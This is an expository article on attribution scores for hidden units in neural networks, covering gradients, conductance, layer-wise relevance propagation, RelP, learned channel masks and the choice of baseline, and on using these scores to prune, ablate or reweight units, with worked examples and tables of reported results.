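# Attribution Scores on Hidden Units and Their Use in Reweighting Neural Networks

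## Hidden units, importance scores and reweighting

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by computing many thousands of intermediate numbers, the values of its hidden units. An attribution score estimates how much one unit, or a small group of them, contributed to a given output. The score can be positive or negative, since a unit in an image classifier may have counted for or against the label "car". A researcher with access to the network can also change these values while it runs, for example by doubling one or setting it to zero. Multiplying them by chosen factors is called reweighting. Researchers can use attribution scores to choose which units to change, then use the effects of those changes to check the scores.

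### The parts of a network

A neural network is a chain of layers, and the layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes the basic arrangement, in which each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by learned weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, the ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation, which varies with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

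Many image networks are convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters across the layer below. Each filter produces a grid of activations, one per position, called a channel. The channels of a layer stacked together form its feature map. A filter that detects red patches yields hundreds of activations, so researchers must decide what counts as one unit. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) treats the whole filter as one unit and adds up the scores of its positions.

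Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector per token, the residual stream, which every layer updates by addition. Attention heads bring in information from other token positions, in proportions that the network computes for each text. The MLP block (or feed-forward block) processes each position separately. It compares the vector with a set of learned patterns, passes each match through a nonlinear function, and adds back one learned vector per pattern, scaled by the result. These scaling values are the activations of the MLP neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the residual stream into logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. A language model has one logit for each token in its vocabulary, and an image classifier has one for each class.

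Because everything enters the residual stream by addition, the logits split into a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it out:

logits = (all head outputs + all MLP outputs + input embedding) × final matrix

If we treat the network's normalization steps as fixed, we can thus read the direct contribution of each head and each MLP block from the sum. This contribution includes only what a component sends straight to the output, so an early head whose output feeds a later head may matter a great deal even when its own term is small.

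MLP neurons make better units than single dimensions of the residual stream because they are more likely to be meaningful individually. Ferrando and colleagues explain why using a purely linear network of two matrices. If we rotate the activations between the matrices and undo the rotation in the second matrix, every individual activation changes but the outputs stay the same. A single activation in such a network can therefore hardly mean anything by itself. In an MLP, a nonlinear function applied to each activation separately removes this freedom to rotate.

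Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that tries to separate these features. It converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called SAE latents, most of which are zero on any given input. It then rebuilds the activations by multiplying each latent by a fixed direction and adding the results. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for language models, reports that the list is typically 16 to 128 times as long as the activation vector it replaces. The rebuilt activations may not match the originals exactly, and small errors can accumulate in later layers.

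The term *hidden unit* covers neurons, channels, attention heads and SAE latents. These differ a good deal, but one can score and change any of them.

### Cutting the network in two

Pick a layer and cut the network there. The early part, f, takes the input x and produces the activations h = f(x), a list with one entry per hidden unit. The late part, g, turns h into the output, so that the whole network is

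F(x) = g(f(x)) = g(h).

*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) calls such a cut a slice. In a transformer, if h contains only the MLP neurons of one layer, g also depends on information that the residual stream carries past them. The notation omits this information, which is held constant.

The output has to be a single number, called the target, which can be the logit of a class, the log-probability of a completion, or a difference between two such quantities. Leino and colleagues point out that using the score for "cat" as the target addresses why the network classified an image as a cat, while using the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog" addresses how it tells the two apart. A unit that detects fur might raise both class scores equally, so it would get a high attribution score for "cat" and one near zero for the difference.

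Scoring assigns to each entry of h a signed estimate of its contribution to the target. Most methods build on the gradient, the list of slopes that give, for each entry, how fast the target rises when that entry rises slightly and the others stay put. Reweighting replaces h with a rescaled copy:

F_w(x) = g(w ⊙ h),

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry and w holds one factor per unit. A factor of one leaves a unit alone and a factor of zero removes it. Anything in between shrinks it, and anything above one amplifies it.

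Suppose the late part is 2h₁ − 3h₂ + 5h₃, and a photograph produces the activations 4, 1 and 0. The target is 8 − 3 + 0 = 5, and with zero as the baseline, the obvious scores are 8, −3 and 0. Removing h₂ raises the target to 8, and multiplying h₁ by 1.5 instead raises it to 9. Multiplying h₃ by any factor has no effect because its activation is zero. Switching on an inactive unit requires adding to its activation. Steering can do this, since it adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the layer's activations. For an SAE latent that is already active, multiplying and adding can produce the same change, so doubling a latent whose activation is 3 is the same as adding three times its direction.

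Removing a unit does not have to mean setting its activation to zero, either. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) lists the alternatives as substituting the unit's average activation or its activation on another input. Mueller adds that researchers generally regard zero as a poor choice unless it is the unit's default value, as it is for SAE latents.

When the late part is linear, any sensible scoring method returns the numbers above. Late parts are not always linear, and sensible methods can then return different scores.

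### Three questions about a unit

"Important" is a slippery word for a hidden unit. Binder (2022), in *XAI beyond looking at heatmaps*, a lecture on explainable AI, makes the general point that there are as many definitions of explanation as there are questions. Three of them are easy to confuse:

1. What does the unit respond to?
2. Would the output change if the unit changed?
3. How much did the unit contribute to the output on this input?

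What a unit responds to depends only on the early part f. To find out what that is, one can collect the images that activate a channel most strongly and see what they have in common. Network Dissection, described in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024), does this more systematically. It marks the image regions where a unit's activation exceeds a very high threshold and measures how well they overlap with regions that people have labelled as, say, "wheel" or "grass". If the overlap is large enough, the unit counts as a detector for that concept. The procedure doesn't involve the late part g, so a channel could count as a perfect wheel detector even if g makes no use of it. Leino and colleagues warn that a unit can be highly active without contributing to the prediction.

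Whether the output would change depends on g and on the size of the change considered. The gradient measures the effect of small changes. But Montavon and colleagues point out that, for a network that detects cars, sensitivity shows what would make an image more or less a car rather than what makes it a car. In the example above, h₃ has the steepest slope of the three units but contributes nothing, because the feature it represents is absent from the photograph.

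Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate the reverse case with a network that doubles its input and caps the result at 1. When the input is 1, the hidden unit has the value 2. Changing the unit slightly has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero, but setting the unit to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0. Although the output depends entirely on this unit, a researcher who looked only at the gradient would conclude that it didn't depend on the unit at all.

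A unit's contribution depends on both its activation and the late part of the network. For Montavon and colleagues, a feature is relevant if it is present in the data and the model reacts to it. This definition is clear enough when g is linear. When g is nonlinear, several units may produce an effect jointly, and one needs a rule for dividing the credit among them. Mueller borrows an example from the philosophy of causation in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Both rocks hit it at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it. The bottle would still break if either rock were removed, so by the removal test neither rock made a difference, even though the rocks broke the bottle.

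The same case is easy to build into a network. Suppose g adds the activations of two units and caps the sum at 1, and both activations are 1. Removing either unit leaves the output at 1, so a removal test gives each a score of 0. A rule that divides the whole output fairly between them gives each a score of one half. Both results are correct. The removal scores predict the effect of deleting one unit, which the equal shares do not, but only the equal shares suggest that deleting both would matter.

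### What people do with the scores

The most cautious use of a score is to rank units for inspection. Leino and colleagues, for instance, pick out the most influential channels and display the parts of the image that drive them. This leaves the network unchanged, so a bad score only wastes some of the researcher's time.

A second use is to remove units. Researchers can remove those with high scores to see whether the behaviour disappears, or prune those with low scores to save computation. Samek (2024), in the lecture slides *From Feature Attributions to Next-Generation Explainable AI*, describes the idea of pruning a general image classifier with 1,000 classes down to a small one that only has to tell cats from dogs.

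Scaling strengthens or weakens some units in a trained network without removing any. Zhang and colleagues group it with ablation as amplitude manipulation and observe that the same operation can serve diagnosis or control. It leaves the learned weights unchanged, so one can undo it at any time. A drawback is that rescaling a unit that responds to several unrelated things affects all of them. Experimenters also usually have to find the right scaling factor by trial and error.

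Finally, scores can weight the features while training continues. In *Explanation-Guided Training for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification*, Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) compute scores during each round of training, magnify the features with positive scores, shrink those with negative ones, and train the network on the resulting predictions alongside its ordinary ones. According to Binder's lecture, the network uses its features unweighted at prediction time, so any lasting effect must lie in the learned weights. This makes success harder to interpret than it is for removal or scaling, because the network has adapted to the weighting, and higher accuracy after training does not show that the scores were right.

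### Explanations as a means of improving models

Researchers use these methods mostly for practical reasons. Pruning makes models smaller and faster. Emphasizing the right features may help a model generalize to data unlike its training set. Another aim is to remove unwanted behaviour. In an example from Samek's slides, photographs of skin lesions often contain pen marks, plasters or rulers, and a classifier can come to rely on these instead of the lesion. If researchers can find the units responsible for this shortcut, suppressing them may take fewer resources than training a new model.

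Using explanations in this way was still fairly new when Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues surveyed it in *Beyond Explaining* (2022). They wrote that researchers had developed many explanation methods but seldom used them for anything except visualization. Their survey groups the exceptions by where the explanation is applied. *IMPACTX* (Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the survey's four main approaches to improving performance. An explanation can alter the training data, for example by prompting new samples that counteract a shortcut, or it can scale, mask or transform the intermediate features. It can also add a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, for relying on the wrong part of an image, or modify the gradients through which the network learns. Reweighting hidden units belongs with the intermediate features, whether it happens during training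 or afterwards. Pruning belongs to a further category, changes to the model itself, which Gupta and Narayanan mention in their account of the survey.

Weber and colleagues concluded that such methods can bring significant benefits but need to be used carefully, because their success varies with the model, the dataset and the explanation method. The field has since grown quickly, and much of it has moved to language models; the 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues collects more than 200 papers. Researchers have also begun to use interventions to test the explanations. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, built a web tool for image models that attributes a prediction to SAE latents and lets the user suppress or amplify those latents to see how the model responds.

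## How a hidden unit is scored

As before, h = f(x) holds the activations of one layer, and g is the rest of the network, which turns them into the target. A scoring method estimates how much each entry of h contributed to g(h). The simplest methods use only the given input. Others average over a range of inputs, pass the target backwards through the layers, or search for a small set of units that can maintain the target without the others.

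### Activations and gradients

The cheapest score is the activation itself:

score of unit i = hᵢ

One forward pass gives the activation of every unit. Activation measures how strongly a unit responds and doesn't depend on g or the target, so the score is the same whether the target is "cat" or "dog". Its sign isn't useful either, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. A unit that counts heavily against a class can therefore score as high as one that counts heavily for it.

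In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) looked for the neurons that the language model LLaMA2-7B relies on for a particular language. An older method, LAPE, picks neurons by how likely they are to be active on text in that language. When Le and Li set LAPE's Vietnamese neurons to zero, accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test was 38.3%, slightly above the intact model's 37.2%. They then picked the same number of neurons using relevance scores, which come from the LRP family described below. Zeroing these cut accuracy to 22.3%, while zeroing random neurons lowered it by about one point. However, zeroing the relevance-based Vietnamese neurons also cut English accuracy from 45.8% to 35.2%, and zeroing the relevance-based Chinese neurons lowered Chinese accuracy less than zeroing random ones did.

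The gradient brings in the rest of the network:

score of unit i = ∂g/∂hᵢ

One forward and one backward pass give the slope, or gradient, for every unit in every layer. Gradients measure the effect of small changes, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing a unit, as the previous examples showed. They also become noisy in deep networks, which *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) attributes to "gradient shattering", the tendency of gradients in such networks to behave erratically.

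Multiplying the two gives gradient times activation:

score of unit i = hᵢ × ∂g/∂hᵢ

This score takes the same amount of computation as the previous one. An inactive unit now scores zero, and when g is linear the scores are the exact contributions. Geometrically, the score is how far the target falls along the tangent to g from the current activation back to zero. If g curves between those two points, the score can be too small or too large.

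### Completeness and the missing biases

We would like a layer's scores to add up to something. A method has the property of completeness if they sum to the change in output between the baseline x′ and the input x:

Σᵢ scoreᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

Such scores show how much of the change in the output each unit accounts for. If the output rose by 10 and a unit scores 2, the unit accounts for a fifth of the rise.

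Gradient times activation lacks this property whenever later layers have biases, the fixed numbers that neurons add to their weighted sums. To see why, consider a ReLU network at one particular input. Each ReLU in g is either on, in which case it passes its sum along unchanged, or off. With that pattern fixed, g is a linear function of h plus a constant, and the constant comes entirely from the biases. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, writes out the full sum for any layer:

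g(h) = Σᵢ hᵢ × ∂g/∂hᵢ + Σ b × ∂g/∂b

where the second sum runs over all the biases b in later layers. Gradient times activation keeps the first sum and drops the second.

The dropped part can be large. For a photograph of a gazelle, the image classifier ResNet-50 gave the class "gazelle" a score of 18.3, but the sums for its layers were far from that, and many were negative. Grabska-Barwińska then shrank the biases to zero and fine-tuned the network to match its old outputs, and it kept over 99% of its performance. The sum for every layer then equalled the new class score, 20.2, exactly.

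It is less clear whether this improved the explanations. Heatmaps that show the sign of each region's contribution became more accurate, but those that show only its importance hardly improved, and Grabska-Barwińska concluded that completeness isn't essential for interpretability. That may be true for people viewing heatmaps, but completeness matters more when units are multiplied by factors derived from their scores, because a wrong sign would shrink a unit that should grow.

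### Following the path from a baseline

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at a single point with an average of slopes along a path. For an image, the baseline x′ might be all black, and the path is a gradual fade from black to the photograph as α goes from 0 to 1. Input feature i then scores

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, one computes the slopes at several points along the fade and averages them, which takes one backward pass per point. The scores are complete up to the error of this approximation.

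There are two ways to bring this to a hidden layer. One is to fade the activations themselves from their baseline values h′ to h:

score of unit i = (hᵢ − hᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂g(h′ + α(h − h′))/∂hᵢ dα

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes scores of this kind with ten backward passes. If all the units in the layer change together, the scores add up to g(h) − g(h′). If only one unit changes, the integral exactly equals the effect of replacing that unit's activation, but each unit then needs its own set of runs.

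The other way is conductance, which Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced. The fade stays at the input, and the hidden activations go wherever the early part of the network takes them:

Cond(hⱼ) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ × ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ dα

This looks worse than it is. If we move the sum inside the integral, the terms involving the input combine into dhⱼ/dα, the rate at which the unit changes as the image fades in:

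Cond(hⱼ) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ × dhⱼ/dα dα

To score a unit, we multiply its small change at each moment of the fade by the output's current slope with respect to that unit, then add up the products. If the whole signal passes through the layer, the products for all its units sum, at each moment, to the small change in the output. Over the whole fade these changes sum to F(x) − F(x′), so completeness holds.

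Internal influence, the measure of Leino and colleagues, is the same integral without the second factor:

IntInf(hⱼ) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ dα

This score is an average slope, so it measures the output's typical sensitivity to the unit but not how much the unit's activation changed or in which direction. It takes about as much compute as integrated gradients.

Conductance has weaknesses of its own. It required so much computation in 2018 that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their main tests to 100 images. Like all path methods, it depends on the choice of baseline. A unit that is inactive for both the black image and the photograph can also receive a nonzero conductance if it switches on and off again during the fade while the slope changes.

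### Three one-unit networks

Dhamdhere and colleagues compare the methods on networks so small that the right answer is obvious. Each has one input x, one hidden unit y and an output z, with x = 0 as the baseline. Since x affects z only through y, the score of y should equal z.

| Network | Input | Output | Gradient × activation | Internal influence | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2x, z = min(y, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
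| y = x, z = max(y − 1, 0) | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| y = −x, z = y | 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

(The paper prints max for min in the first network, and for the second it uses an input just below 1, where the slope is zero. The table corrects both.)

The first network is the capped one from the previous section. It saturates, so its slope past the cap is 0, and so is gradient times activation. During the fade, y climbs from 0 to 2, and the output rises with it until y reaches 1, then stays flat. Conductance gives the unit a score of 1 × 1 for the first stretch and adds 0 for the second.

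In the second network, gradient times activation gives too high a score. The slope at y = 1.1 is 1, so the score is 1.1, eleven times the output. Conductance counts only the last 0.1 of the unit's increase, because the unit had no effect on the output until it passed 1.

Both errors come from leaving out a bias. The second network has a bias of −1, and 1.1 − 1 = 0.1. In the first network, a ReLU can implement the cap as 1 − max(1 − y, 0). At y = 2 the ReLU outputs 0, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the leading bias.

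The third network is linear, so gradient times activation gives the right score. Internal influence gets it wrong because it only averages the slope of the output with respect to y. That slope is +1 throughout, but the output falls because y falls from 0 to −1.

### How conductance did in 2018

Dhamdhere and colleagues also tested the scores on GoogLeNet, an image classifier, treating each of its filters as one unit. They took 100 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and for each image removed the ten highest-scoring filters one at a time. They removed a filter by setting its bias to minus infinity, so that it never fired. They then correlated each filter's score with the resulting drop in the class score.

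| Score | Correlation with the effect of removing one filter |
|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 |
| Activation | 0.07 |

Conductance comes second here, but the authors warn that the test favours gradient times activation. Removing one filter while the others stay in place is close to measuring a slope with a large step, and gradient times activation is the slope-based estimate of that effect. The test can therefore show that activations are nearly useless as scores, but not which of the top two methods better describes how the filters work together. The comparison is also a little uneven because each method was tested on its own top ten filters rather than a common set.

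Removing several filters together is a harder test. On average, removing 3.7 high-conductance filters, out of more than 5,000, changed the network's prediction. Only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten removals, and the maximum was 16. Removing the top ten filters by internal influence changed the prediction for just 5 images. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance only with internal influence in this test, so the results don't show whether conductance beats gradient times activation.

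Their third test does compare the two. They chose four sets of five ImageNet classes, picked the filters that scored highest for each set, and trained a linear classifier on those filters alone. The table gives the average accuracy over the four sets; random guessing would get 20%.

| Filters used | Conductance | Gradient × activation | Internal influence | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68.85% | 56.94% | 48.50% | 46.52% |
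| 10 | 81.58% | 76.01% | 62.23% | 48.51% |
| 20 | 87.79% | 84.39% | 72.50% | 60.45% |

Conductance leads by twelve points with five filters and by about three with twenty. There were only about 400 test images in total, so the three-point lead could be due to chance. The test also measures something slightly different from contribution, because a filter can carry enough information about a class to train a new classifier on even if the original network makes little use of it.

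The sign problem also appeared in a second, real network, which judged whether a review was positive or negative. Across 100 sentences, internal influence had a correlation of −0.43 with the effect of removing a filter, compared with 0.88 for conductance. The paper attributes this to the numbers representing the words in this network, which are mostly negative, because internal influence leaves out the factor that would account for their sign. Gradient times activation reached 0.99, though this kind of test favours it.

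### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the target and hands it down one layer at a time. Suppose unit j has relevance Rⱼ. Before its nonlinearity, it computed the sum yⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, where zᵢ is the activation of unit i in the layer below, wᵢⱼ is the weight between them and bⱼ is the bias. The epsilon rule passes relevance down in proportion to the terms of that sum:

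Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ × zᵢwᵢⱼ / (yⱼ + ε × sign(yⱼ))

Unit i's score is the sum of what it receives from all the units above it. The small number ε keeps the fraction finite when positive and negative terms nearly cancel. To score a hidden layer, we stop the propagation at that layer. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), an early application to transformers, stops at the layer whose attention heads it ranks.

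The alpha rule treats positive and negative terms separately:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ × [α × (zᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / yⱼ⁺ − (α − 1) × (zᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / yⱼ⁻]

Here (zᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ is zᵢwᵢⱼ if that product is positive and zero otherwise, and yⱼ⁺ is the sum of the positive terms. The quantities with a minus superscript are defined the same way for negative terms. The parameter α, which is at least 1, sets the weight on the positive terms.

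Suppose unit j has relevance 4 and received +6 from one unit and −2 from another. The epsilon rule assigns those two units relevances of 6 and −2. The alpha rule assigns them 8 and −4 with α = 2, and 4 and 0 with α = 1. Each pair adds up to 4, so we can't choose between them based on completeness alone.

*Explanation-Guided Training for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification* uses LRP scores to weight features during training. It applies the epsilon rule (ε = 0.001) to linear layers and the alpha rule (α = 1) to convolutional layers. With α = 1, a convolutional layer passes no relevance to units that contributed negatively to the result.

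LRP takes about as much computation as one backward pass, and the choice of rule determines what it measures. In a ReLU network, the epsilon rule with a negligible ε gives the same scores as gradient times activation, so it is wrong in the same cases. In the overshooting network above, the output 0.1 becomes a relevance of 0.1 × 1.1 / 0.1 = 1.1 for y, and the bias absorbs the remaining −1. LRP therefore conserves relevance from layer to layer, as is usually claimed, only if the biases count as units or if one redistributes the relevance they absorb. The alpha rule with α = 1 gives the correct 0.1 here, but it still gives 0 for the saturated network when a bias and a ReLU form the cap, because the bias then supplies the whole output.

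### Learning a mask over channels

The methods so far score units individually. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, instead search for a set of channels that is enough to keep the class score high. They give each channel a factor between 0 and 1 and adjust these factors to solve

m_a = argmax over m of [g(m ⊙ h) − λ × P(m)]

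This is reweighting, with the factors *m* learned separately for each image. The penalty *P(m)* fixes the size of the set. It is the squared distance between the factors, sorted from smallest to largest, and a list of zeros followed by exactly *a* ones. With a large λ, the search therefore ends with about *a* channels on and the rest off. Fong and colleagues repeat the search for different values of *a* to find the smallest set that scores at least as high as the intact layer, and they call the result an extremal perturbation.

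In one example on a GoogLeNet layer, 25 of the 528 channels were enough. The method takes 300 optimization steps for each of 21 set sizes, or 6,300 steps per image, while gradient times activation needs a single backward pass.

Unlike a score, a mask has no negative values, so it doesn't show which channels counted against the class. If two channels each suffice for the same job, the smallest mask keeps one and switches off the other, which then looks irrelevant. The search may also exploit quirks of the network. In earlier work on masking image regions, Fong and Vedaldi found that an unrestricted search tends to produce pathological masks that fool the network, and they now prevent this by requiring image masks to be smooth. Channels have no spatial order, so the channel version lacks this safeguard.

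### Relevance propagation in transformers

The original LRP rules suit layers that compute weighted sums. Transformers also normalize their vectors, multiply activations by one another, and use a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to one. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and the LayerNorm normalization step as the main reasons gradient-based explanations of transformers are unreliable.

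LayerNorm illustrates the difficulty because it divides a vector by a measure of its own spread, so doubling the vector leaves the result almost unchanged. The slope along the vector's own direction is therefore nearly zero, and so is the sum of gradient times activation over its entries. Achtibat and colleagues put the loss of relevance at 99% for typical settings. *XAI for Transformers* treats the divisor as a constant on the backward pass, which makes the step plain multiplication and lets relevance pass through. The method, now known as CP-LRP, also holds attention weights constant. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the MLP blocks, where many of the units of interest are.

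AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, sends relevance through the attention weights as well. When two activations are multiplied, each receives half the relevance of the product. For the softmax they derive

Rᵢ = xᵢ × (Rᵢ′ − sᵢ × Σⱼ Rⱼ′)

where xᵢ is an entry going into the softmax, sᵢ is the proportion coming out and R′ is the relevance arriving from above. Scores for hidden neurons come out as a by-product of the same backward pass.

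Most of the tests in the AttnLRP paper concern input tokens rather than hidden units. The researchers replaced tokens in order of their scores and compared how fast LLaMA 2-7B's prediction deteriorated when the most relevant tokens went first and when the least relevant did. A larger gap means a better ranking. On Wikipedia text the gap was 10.93 for AttnLRP, 7.85 for CP-LRP, 4.05 for integrated gradients and 0.18 for gradient times input. AttnLRP's new attention rules mattered less in an image transformer, where CP-LRP's score rose from 2.53 to 6.06 with a variant rule that favours positive contributions, and AttnLRP scored 6.19 with the same variant.

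The evidence for hidden-unit scores comes from examples. In Phi-1.5, a small language model, one neuron scored high for completing "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and it turned out to respond to text about cold. When this neuron was turned off and a neuron for sweets was strongly amplified, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This shows that the scores can locate meaningful neurons, though strongly amplifying the sweets neuron might have produced candy even if the first neuron had been left on.

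*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies a flaw in splitting a product's score equally between its two factors. The scores depend on the order of multiplication, even though the function is the same. Take the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, the three factors receive 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each factor 8 in either order.

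You et al. also compared the scores with the effect of removing one token at a time from BERT, an older language model. On short movie-review sentences, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP, which bypasses the softmax. On longer reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.26. These results seem to contradict those of Achtibat et al., but that test removed tokens cumulatively. Removing tokens one at a time is a questionable standard for any method whose scores must add up to the output. In the product above, removing any one factor lowers the result by the full 24, so the three removal effects total 72 rather than 24.

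*Revisiting LRP* raises a further objection, that existing versions for transformers ignore the encoding of token positions and so lose some of the relevance.

RelP, short for relevance patching, uses LRP to estimate what would happen if a unit's activation took its value from another input. Attribution patching estimates this by multiplying the change in activation by the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula but replace the gradient with a coefficient ρᵢ from LRP:

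score of unit i = (hᵢ^patch − hᵢ) × ρᵢ

The forward pass stays as it was. On the backward pass, the method treats parts of the network as constants:

| Operation | What RelP does on the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalization | Holds the divisor constant |
| Activation function, such as SiLU(x) = x × σ(x) | Holds the multiplier σ(x) constant |
| Attention | Optionally holds the attention weights constant |
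| Product of two activations | Halves the gradient |

The halving is there because gradient times activation credits each factor with the whole product and so counts it twice.

The rule for activation functions also corrects the scores in the first two one-unit networks. The saturated network computes min(2, 1) = 1, which can be written as 2 × 0.5, and holding the 0.5 constant gives y a score of 1. In the overshooting network, the score is 1.1 × (0.1/1.1) = 0.1. Both scores match conductance without any averaging along a path. But the correction works only if each nonlinearity counts as a single operation. If the cap is built from a bias and a ReLU, the score falls back to 0, which is the same dependence on implementation that You and colleagues found for products.

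Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on a task in which a language model must identify who received an object in a sentence. For 100 pairs of prompts, they swapped in activations from the other prompt, measured the true effects, and correlated them with the estimates. Each cell below lists attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
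|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20, 0.99 | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01, 0.96 | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91, 0.95 | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47, 0.62 | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 |

The gains are largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. RelP did worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models tested, so these results don't guarantee equal accuracy on larger models. The experiment also scored whole blocks at each position by summing over their dimensions, rather than scoring single neurons.

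Arora and colleagues tested neuron-level scores in Llama 3.1 8B on sentences in which the verb must agree with its subject, as in "The parents … are". They ranked MLP neurons by score, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average activations. With RelP, keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and setting only those neurons to their averages removed nearly all of it. RelP beat integrated gradients in almost every setting with one backward pass instead of ten, but it brought no improvement for SAE latents in the residual stream.

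Researchers now routinely use RelP as a first step. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system that automatically describes what groups of neurons do, keeps only neurons whose RelP score exceeds 0.5% of the target. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) ranks neurons by RelP score at successive stages of a language model's training, but treats the ranking only as a source of hypotheses. It then replaces the top neurons' activations with their average values, or with their activations from a sentence with the other grammatical number, and counts how many neurons account for at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. A little over a tenth of the way through training, 21 neurons were enough.

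## What a score is measured against

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on some prompt, and the target rises by 1 for each increase of 1 in that activation. The neuron contributes 5 to the target compared with being switched off. If its average activation is 4, it contributes 1 more than usual. If its activation is also 5 on a second prompt, it contributes nothing to the difference in the target between the two prompts. All three numbers are correct, but each uses a different baseline. A unit's importance is therefore defined only relative to a baseline, and it also depends on the target, the set of inputs and the kind of unit.

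### Three baselines

Zero is the simplest baseline because it requires no second input. The score then covers the unit's whole activation. Arora and colleagues use a zero baseline for prompts with no matching counterpart. Mueller's warning about zero applies here too. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives a reason for it in transformers. Because components share the residual stream, zeroing even an irrelevant one can give later components inputs unlike any they normally receive. When the researchers cut a model down to the parts it needed for one task, they had to keep more parts if they zeroed the others than if they set them to their averages.

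When the baseline is the average activation, the score measures what is unusual about the input. A unit with the same activation on every input scores zero, however much the output depends on it. The score also depends on which inputs are averaged. A neuron that detects questions would stand out on a question if the average came from all kinds of text, but not if it came only from other questions.

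The third option is the unit's activation on a contrasting input. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a model should complete with "Mary". In the contrasting prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". Much of the computation is the same for both prompts, such as recognizing English and predicting that a name comes next. Units that do only this have the same activation on both prompts and score zero. The comparison isolates the computation that depends on who gave the bag, but it can't show how the model predicts that a name comes next.

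With a contrasting input, we can also swap activations in either direction. We can put a unit's original activation into the contrasting run to see whether the unit is sufficient to bring back the original answer, or put its contrasting activation into the original run to see whether the unit is necessary. Nanda points out that the two tests can give different results. If either of two units is enough for the answer, only the first test reveals a unit's role, because the other unit still produces the answer when one is removed. If the model needs both units, only the second test does, because restoring one isn't enough to bring the answer back.

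Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can damage a prediction. The replacement removes the information the unit carried about the input, and it can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To separate the two, they search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. Any extra damage from a baseline of zero or the average activation must then be spoofing, since those constants carry no information about the input either.

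They tested this on sentences like Nanda's in GPT-2 small, an early language model. For the median component, replacement with the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacement with zero and 33% as much as replacement with the average. Most of the damage from zeroing therefore did not come from lost information. The rankings also changed, and the one from contrasting prompts had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking from zero and 0.83 with the ranking from averages. These figures come from a single task, and the choice matters less on some others. *Circuit Compositions* (2024), which studies small string-editing operations, found that zero and the average gave similar results for operations on two strings but not for operations on one.

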